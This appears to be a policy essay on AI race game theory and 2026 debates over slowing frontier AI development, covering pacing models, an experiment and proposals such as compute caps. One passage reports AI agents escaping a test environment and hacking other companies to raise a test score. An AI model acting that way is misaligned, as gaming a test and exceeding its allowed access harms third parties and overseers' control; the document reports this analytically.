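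*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds the price of compute to a race model. In this model, cheaper compute makes AI less safe if safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance improves. But a large enough subsidy to a single lab makes AI safer, because that lab can then afford both to win the race and to be very careful.

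## Why rivals who would both prefer to stop may keep going

The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why such a slowdown is hard to arrange. Gan's model can't be used to study this question because its labs never react to each other. Whether labs could slow down without a common rule depends on how soon each would learn that another had stopped, and on what it would do then.

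### Two kinds of game

In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever one player does, the other does better by racing, though both would be better off if neither raced. In a coordination game, each player would hold back if the other did, but would race if the other raced.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a race between two countries that can be either kind of game. Each country chooses to develop AGI carefully or to hurry. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one hurries, it is more likely to finish first. If either hurries, both suffer some expected damage, because an accident or loss of control would harm everyone.

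Suppose coming first is worth 12, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that hurries. If the expected damage from hurrying is 1, each country's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 7 | 3 |
| Hurry | 9 | 6 |

Each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 6 each. They would get 7 each if both were careful, but if they agreed to that, each would gain by breaking the agreement.

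If the damage is 4, the same race becomes a coordination game:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 7 | 0 |
| Hurry | 6 | 3 |

If its rival is careful, a country now loses by hurrying. But if the rival hurries, the damage will come anyway, so the country may as well improve its chance of winning. Whether both are careful or both hurry, neither would want to change its choice alone. Neither would now gain by breaking an agreement that the other keeps, but each must be confident that the other will keep it.

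If a country hurries while its rival is careful, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Winning is worth 10 more than coming second, so the extra 30 percentage points are worth 3. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the damage from hurrying is less than 3, and a coordination game if it is more.

Whether rivals keep going depends on what they believe they stand to gain or lose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that supporters of that view underrate the dangers of haste and may overrate the reward for winning. But a reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging might accept a great deal of risk to build it quickly, seeing it as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

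Players who meet repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues note that AGI makes this harder because its arrival ends the game. In their model, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful work brings large benefits in the meantime. By that logic, cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer.

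### How far a visible race goes

*Racing to Ruin* models two identical firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop. A firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

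Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3%, with a 2% chance of disaster. The firm stands to gain 3% of its future profits and expects to lose 2% of them, so it continues. When the monthly hazard passes 3%, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. The general condition for continuing is

proportional gain in profit from a little more progress > hazard

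The firm calculates this gain as if its rival were standing still.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither has a reason to race past the point where further progress would add more danger than profit. A firm left racing alone at that point would stop, so each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will stop too.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how high the hazard of disaster can get before rivals stop. Progress makes a firm's product 30% more valuable a year, and a firm that is a year ahead takes 73% of the market. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. When two firms are level, the gain from a little more progress is 80% a year: 30% from the better product and 50% from customers who leave the rival. The hazard reaches 80% after about three and a half years, and the chance that disaster has happened by then is 78%.

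But if both firms advance together, neither takes customers from the other, and each gains only the 30%. If they could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop after one year, when the chance of disaster is 22%. Between one year and three and a half years, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by continuing whatever the other does. After that, they are in a coordination game. Being able to observe each other perfectly would solve the coordination problem but not the prisoner's dilemma.

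### When news of a stop arrives late

A lab could stop its most dangerous research without its rivals noticing for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let each firm learn of the other's stop only after a random delay. In their numerical example, the firms have already passed the ceiling. Disaster would take a year to arrive on average, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year. Future profits are discounted at 10% a year. Their formulas then give these values to a firm:

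| What happens | Value, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The firm stops first; its rival learns of this after a month on average and stops | 9.1 |
| The same, with an average delay of a year | 4.7 |
| The same, with an average delay of 15 years | 1.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.7 |

A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the rival takes more than 15 years on average to find out, stopping first is worth less than racing. Neither firm then has a reason to stop alone, so both can keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain. They could still both stop if each expected the other to stop at the same moment.

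A 15-year delay is very long when disaster is a year away on average, so slow detection alone is a weak obstacle in this example. Slow detection matters more if firms are impatient. At a discount rate of 30%, the critical delay falls to five years.

Shorter detection delays still prolong the race, because each firm would like the other to stop first. A firm that outlasts its rival earns some extra profit before it learns that the rival has stopped. That profit is small when detection is fast, while every extra day of racing endangers both firms. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

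### When firms doubt each other

So far we have assumed that each firm knows the other will stop when stopping is in its interest. Suppose instead that each firm might be irrational and never stop. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, the outcome depends on trust as follows.

If trust is below about 9%, neither firm ever stops, because a firm that did would probably give up its profits for nothing. Between about 9% and 17%, two rational firms might both stop at once on an agreed date, or they might race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Neither would stop first without such an agreement. Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep going for too long. Two rational firms may still delay, but they are unlikely to race forever. At 50% trust, the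 chance that they race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because, in the example, a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. They are also a poor guide to safety, since a single firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. If each of two firms has a 90% chance of being rational, there is a 19% chance that at least one is not. With five firms, that chance would be 41%.

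A lab could rationally behave like the firm that never stops if it sincerely believes that the danger is small. In this model, trust could therefore mean confidence that a rival sees the same danger, and a lab could strengthen that confidence by sharing evidence about risks.

Faster detection can at first make an early stop harder. Consider two firms with 8% trust that have agreed on a date to stop. On that date, each can stop as promised or keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof protects it against the 92% chance that its rival never will, and this protection is worth 0.40 years of profit. A firm stops only if it expects to gain more than that from a rational rival's cooperation:

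| Average detection delay | Expected gain from stopping on the agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 3 months | 0.09 | 0.54 |

If each firm needs three years to confirm that the other has stopped, waiting for proof means years of extra danger, so both keep their agreement to stop. If confirmation takes one year, waiting adds little enough danger that both prefer to wait for the other, and neither stops. Stopping first isn't worthwhile with a one-year delay, but it is with a three-month delay, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

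In this example, the reversal happens only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection turns a possible stop into a likely one. Below about 5%, no speed of detection is enough. Rivals who barely trust each other would therefore do better with fast monitoring than with a modest improvement on slow monitoring.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if existing technology stays dangerous, firms respond to how fast the hazard is rising instead of how high it is. Suppose progress raises profits by 15% a year, the discount rate is 10%, and another year's progress would add 4 percentage points to the permanent yearly hazard. A firm facing a hazard of 10% would stop, because the added hazard would cut the value of its future profits by about 20% (4/(10 + 10)), which outweighs the 15% gain. At a hazard of 30%, the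 firm would have less to lose, and the cut would be only 10% (4/(10 + 30)), so it would continue.

### Choosing a speed instead of stopping for good

A real lab that paused could start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to an all-out race. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm can race. There is no danger while AI stays within what people know how to make safe. Once the leading firm goes beyond that, both firms face a hazard that lasts until safety knowledge catches up, even if development has paused. Pacing here means both firms advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

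Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by 50% and lowers its rival's by 25%, and safety advances half as fast as full-speed development. If both firms race, their profits grow by 25% a year. If both slow to the speed of safety, their profits grow by 12.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points less. If the hazard of running ahead of safety is below 12.5% a year, both firms prefer to race, and no agreement to slow down will last.

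A firm that slows to half speed alone gives up 25 percentage points of growth, half of the 50% it gets from its own work. If the hazard is above 25%, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing can't be sustained. Between 12.5% and 25%, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. More dangerous technology makes restraint easier in this model. Faster progress on safety also makes it easier, because the firms then have less to give up.

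One firm usually can't get both firms to switch from racing to pacing by slowing down first. In a separate numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed. If the two firms had instead started level and both paced, each would have ended up with about 16% more than if both had raced. The threat that both will race from then on if either speeds up can keep them pacing.

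The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it begins to earn money and create danger. A firm that races in secret for a year while its rival works at half speed gains half a year's lead before the rival can react. With the growth rates above, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 30%, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

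| Hazard of running ahead of safety | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% a year | Pacing fails even without a delay |
| 13% | 3 months |
| 15% | 14 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 25% or more | Any delay |

A few months of secrecy matter a lot if the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, but hardly at all if it is much higher. In the first case, an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee) could make pacing possible by revealing progress before deployment. Earlier disclosure never makes pacing harder in this model, because neither firm doubts that the other is rational.

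The firms in both models care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A lab that also cared about everyone else's losses would be willing to pace at a lower hazard. But an arrangement that suits both firms may still be dangerous for others. Fudenberg and Koh find that in some cases firms can earn more by taking turns running ahead of safety than by pacing.

### Unequal rivals

Both models give the two firms the same profit opportunities, though in the second one firm can have a lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two countries with unequal chances of building superintelligence. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far apart their chances are and on how bad they think losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

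If both countries fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. With somewhat less fear they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. With little fear they both race, especially when they are almost level. In a fourth outcome, possible only when the rivals differ, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Verifying the leader's pause would not help in that case, since the country behind would race even if it were certain the leader had stopped.

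Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more likely in this model, because neither country can be confident that it would win by sprinting. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is growing, but the opinion polls and open letters they cite are weak evidence of what either country's leaders would do.

More rivals create different problems. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more than two firms if they can all observe each other perfectly, but their results on slow detection and doubt cover only two firms.

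### What people did when they fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han tested in an experiment whether people in a race behave as such models suggest. Unsafe development always earned a player more points in the current round. Two players got 2 points each if both chose unsafe development and 1 each if both chose safe development. If only one chose unsafe development, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The winner of the race got 100 points, worth £2, but a winner who suffered a setback lost everything.

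The total payoffs for players who never change their choice show what kind of game each group faced. They assume a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column gives the share of unsafe choices people made from the second round on:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
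| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, so the game is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination game. At 60% and 90% it is a coordination game, in which a player whose rival chooses safety does best by choosing it too. People still chose unsafe development more than half the time, though two safe players would have earned at least twice as much as two unsafe ones.

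Players could also change their choice from round to round, which makes safety harder to sustain. A player who takes one risk and then plays safe finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60%, this strategy wins the prize with less than a 7% chance of a setback.

Players showed a strong tendency to copy their opponents. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Similar reciprocal behavior is common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. This pattern can't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both also depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

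The weaker evidence on falling behind comes from rounds that followed a safe choice by both players, where each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared and may have reversed.

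The difference between the 10% group and the others is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and may not be due to risk alone. The researchers added that group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. About 70% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

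The effect sizes from the original experiment don't show how strongly a lab would react to a rival's shortcut. The participants were online volunteers with an average age of 28, playing for a few pounds and with two minutes to make each decision. A lab's leaders have months, advisers and far more to lose, and they face several rivals whose progress they can only estimate. Replacing people with AI doesn't bring the game closer to a lab's situation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had frontier language models play the same race and reports that they followed more extreme policies than people did.

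## Three views on pace: keep going, slow down, or stop

In the race models, the size of the danger and how fast safety research reduces it are assumptions. People argued publicly about both in 2026. On September 12 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and by that evening the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had agreed with him. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Senator Bernie Sanders and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project wanted to go further than Amodei and stop AI development.

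### Keep going

"Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was open to "some guardrails" but called losing the lead a threat to national security. On this view, an American slowdown wouldn't remove the danger if Chinese labs are going to build the same systems anyway. It would only let them finish first, perhaps with less care.

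In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. But a slowdown shorter than the lead would leave the United States in front, and he thinks Washington can lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Chinese labs would also have less to copy if American labs published and released less, though nobody knows how much that would slow them.

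The Trump administration has itself delayed AI models when it saw a specific danger. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June the administration banned Anthropic's two most advanced models for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do, and Amodei doesn't dispute this. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what this could mean in a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive today has about 40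 years left. If safe superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, the average would be about 1,400 years. For someone who cares only about how long people now alive can expect to live, building it beats never building it if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

where P is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any P below about 97%.

Few people propose never building it, however, and a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, so even if safe AI would end all deaths at once, waiting a year would save more of today's people than would die during the wait if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. When Bostrom allowed for safety research, he found that the best plan in many cases was to move quickly until the AI was nearly ready, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.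 He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

These results count only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian who counts future generations equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The economic cost of delay works in a similar way. If AI would raise the world's growth rate by five percentage points, a one-year delay would leave the world about 5% poorer in each later year. But growth can't continue at that rate forever. Once it levels off, the delayed economy reaches the same level a year later, and the loss stops.

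Other critics think the danger is exaggerated. Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and said robots would not take over the world. Huang's advice on AI development was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia makes more money if labs follow that advice. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which has less at stake, has published research disputing that recursive self-improvement will produce an autonomous, all-powerful system.

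AI could do enormous damage without being all-powerful. Amodei's most immediate fear is that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In September he thought this might be possible in six to twelve months.

Some opponents worry most about who would benefit from a slowdown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to hold back newer ones. If every lab had to spend $50 million a year on audits and outside evaluators, the expense would be small for Anthropic, which earned $17 billion in a single quarter. But it would equal 25% of the research computing budget of a lab that spends $200 million a year, as some Chinese labs do. Amodei wants audit and evaluation requirements, but he also wants a limit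 on how fast the most capable models may improve, which would have the opposite effect because it would restrict the leading labs first.

Jeremy Howard, an open-source AI developer quoted in Willison (2026), would rather open up recursive self-improvement to everyone. He wrote in June that if Anthropic truly wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, the lab with the best model should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. This rule would keep any one lab from pulling far ahead, but it wouldn't quite stop progress at the frontier, since a second lab could use the model to build a better one. The drawback of openness is that nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

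A pause might also end with a sudden jump. If labs stopped research for a year while companies kept building data centers at the recent rate, the labs could restart with over four times as much compute. The extra compute alone would be worth five to six months of normal progress, based on estimates by Ho and colleagues. A year's pause would therefore delay AI by only six or seven months, and people would have little time to adjust when it ended. The jump would be smaller if better methods now matter more than compute, as Kaplan believes. Investors would also probably fund fewer data centers during a pause, and a government could limit how much compute the labs used for research when they restarted.

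Trump's position softened a little during the fall. *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him in early November saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, 2026).

### How the call to slow down grew

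In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it. The labs carried on, as the institute recalled in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). In 2026 the labs' leaders took up the idea, moving over nine months from wishing for more time to proposing a slowdown.

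In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke together in Davos. Hassabis thought AI that could match people at everything was five to ten years away. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said "a slightly slower pace" than even he expected might be good, though it would need coordination. Amodei expected such AI in one or two years but said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him he could just slow down. Amodei answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

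In June Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake. Fortune (2026) reported that the company supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions". Pigman, in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, adds that Anthropic compared such an agreement to nuclear arms control but expected it to be harder, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

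The danger became less abstract in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its model training as a result. METR later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

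A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

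By early September Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". A few days later the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

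Amodei's essay followed that Saturday. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents would do. He proposed that labs let in embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators.

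*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the next nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier, and he said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". None of them had said how much they would slow down.

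### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter made little sense, because nobody could say what labs would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of serious deception or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers can study the problem directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

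This explains why researchers can use extra time better now. It is less convincing as a case against having slowed down in 2023, since people could have spent that time on something other than alignment experiments. The signers of the July statement complained that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down, and three more years would have helped people build them.

Amodei also wants to give politics time to catch up. In a separate June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

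Even so, Amodei rejected a pause on November 30, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. He instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly a lab could use a new model to build its successors, and let the government hold back dangerous models. His rejection of a pause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June report, which presented a temporary pause as an option worth having, unless he meant only that nobody could arrange one now.

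His confidence rests partly on what he calls a race to the top, in which one careful company makes others more careful. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

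Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but thinks the harm outweighs it, because Anthropic's example also encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's own safety practices far from good enough. The history of self-restraint also weakens Amodei's case. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article by academics reprinted from The Conversation, contrasts two examples. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and did much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of what they knew about its risks. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. The position of AI labs is more like Boeing's. Amodei would presumably answer that this is why he wants a law.

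### Stop

The AI Futures Project agrees with Amodei about much of the danger but thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping on safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long enough slowdown probably needs China's agreement.

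Lifland's group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down. This fallback is close to what Amodei wants to do from the start.

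Pausing before there is a deal could use up the lead and gain nothing. If Chinese labs are four months behind and keep working, a three-month pause leaves the United States one month ahead, with less to offer in negotiations. Fudenberg and Koh's leader lost little by slowing down first, but it had only a small lead to give up. A real government that valued its lead highly might not take that risk. But a country that asks its rival to stop while its own labs work at full speed isn't very convincing.

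Sanders wants Congress to act without waiting for a deal. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" and warns that a construction ban would crash the AI market. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, argue that limiting compute doesn't give safety work more time and only lets politicians ration progress. That goes too far, since compute has accounted for nearly half of the improvement in the best models. But labs could still look for better methods using the chips they already have, so the ban would slow development much less than a halt to research would. It would at least prevent the jump in AI capabilities that could follow a research pause if companies kept building data centers during it.

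In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The libertarian magazine objects that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. To ban a technology before it exists, lawmakers have to describe its early signs, and a broad description may cover products that people already use. If the description is narrow, a lab may be able to build something dangerous that doesn't match it.

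By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban on only recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so the most realistic version of "stop" now overlaps with the strictest version of "slow down".

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to how large the risk is and how quickly people can reduce it. The earlier calculation about a year's delay can be extended to several years. Suppose that 0.75% of people die each year until safe AI arrives and ends all deaths, that the AI kills everyone if it isn't safe, and that only people now alive count. If labs wait t years and the remaining risk is then p, the share of today's people who survive is

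(1 − p) × 0.9925^t

The number of whole years that makes this share as large as possible is:

| Chance of catastrophe without delay | Each year of work halves the risk | Each year of work cuts the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 3 years | 4 years |
| 1% | none | none |

The 75% estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, and the 10% from surveys of AI researchers. Trump and Huang would presumably put the risk at 1% or less, and at that level delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Amodei is optimistic about alignment research, so his view is near the first column. Lifland is more doubtful, so his is nearer the second, where a high risk justifies a very long wait. If time did nothing to reduce the risk, the justified delay would be "none" in every row.

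The table makes delay look more harmful than it probably is, because even very good AI wouldn't end all deaths immediately. It also makes delay look easier than it is, because it leaves out other countries.

How long the United States can wait without China depends on how far ahead it is. The four-month gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones, many of them Chinese, is only a rough guide. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips, so the real lead may be longer. But if the lead is close to four months, the United States couldn't safely take the year or two that Amodei wants on its own, or any of the longer waits in the table. He needs either chip controls that greatly lengthen the lead or an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project also wants an agreement, and disagrees with him mainly about whether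 to stop before there is one.

The last disagreement is about the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would like to make other companies do the tests and audits it already does. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, did delay OpenAI's share sale, and said it was for safety.

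The academics in EconoTimes suggest a slowdown might also head off Sanders's ban, keep Chinese rivals from catching up, and let overstretched labs turn to making profits. It could also give labs an excuse if progress was about to stall anyway.

Trump and Sacks both suspect the companies, but for conflicting reasons. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thinks the regulation would protect them. Sacks also says they fear lawsuits if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. That may be true, but a lab that only wanted protection would have asked for weaker liability and a shield from lawsuits. In his November essay, Amodei opposes any weakening of that liability and says that obeying a new AI law shouldn't shield a company from being sued.

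Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election trick. This is a poor test of sincerity, because even a worried lab may refuse to slow down first. As in Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone risks losing the prize to its rivals. Anthropic has nevertheless taken some steps alone. It has let in evaluators, delayed a training run by six weeks, and agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in its research. Lifland expects these delays to have modest effects.

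A company can profit from a true claim, so Anthropic's motives don't show whether AI is dangerous. They matter more when outsiders have to take its word. For example, Anthropic redacted from METR's report much of the evidence on how fast its research is accelerating, so outsiders can't check that evidence. Its motives also matter when officials decide who writes the rules. Karpf points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books, and argues that embedded evaluators will be just as easy to capture unless a government requires them and can punish the labs.

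## Ways to slow development and the delay each would bring

Amodei wants an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous, and Lifland wants many more. How much time a slowdown would gain depends on what it restricts. The main proposals use four methods:

| Method | What it limits | What triggers the limit | What labs could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The share of compute used for capability research | A date, or a milestone such as AI that can do all of a lab's programming | Serve customers, study safety and do some capability research |
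| Waiting period | The use of a new model to help build its successors | The completion of a more capable model | Test and sell the new model, and do research with older ones |
| Capability limit | How capable the next model may be | A score on an agreed measure | Use existing models and look for better methods |
| Safety case | The risk a lab may create | An assessment that the risk is too high | Anything that assessors accept as safe enough |

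### Capping research compute

A compute cap limits the share of a lab's compute that may go to capability research, which is work that makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen suggest a cap of 15% from January 2027. They would count every job that even partly improves capabilities, including experiments, producing training data, training runs, and running AI models that help with these. In one of their examples, a lab cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%, and gives more to safety research and monitoring for misuse. The lab would still earn money from its chips, so a cap need not reduce total spending.

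The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested setting minimums instead. Once AI could fully automate programming, labs would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring 100% for customers would amount to a pause.

A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects involve both. The group proposes making labs publish what they do with the safety share. A lab that used it to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. But labs might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

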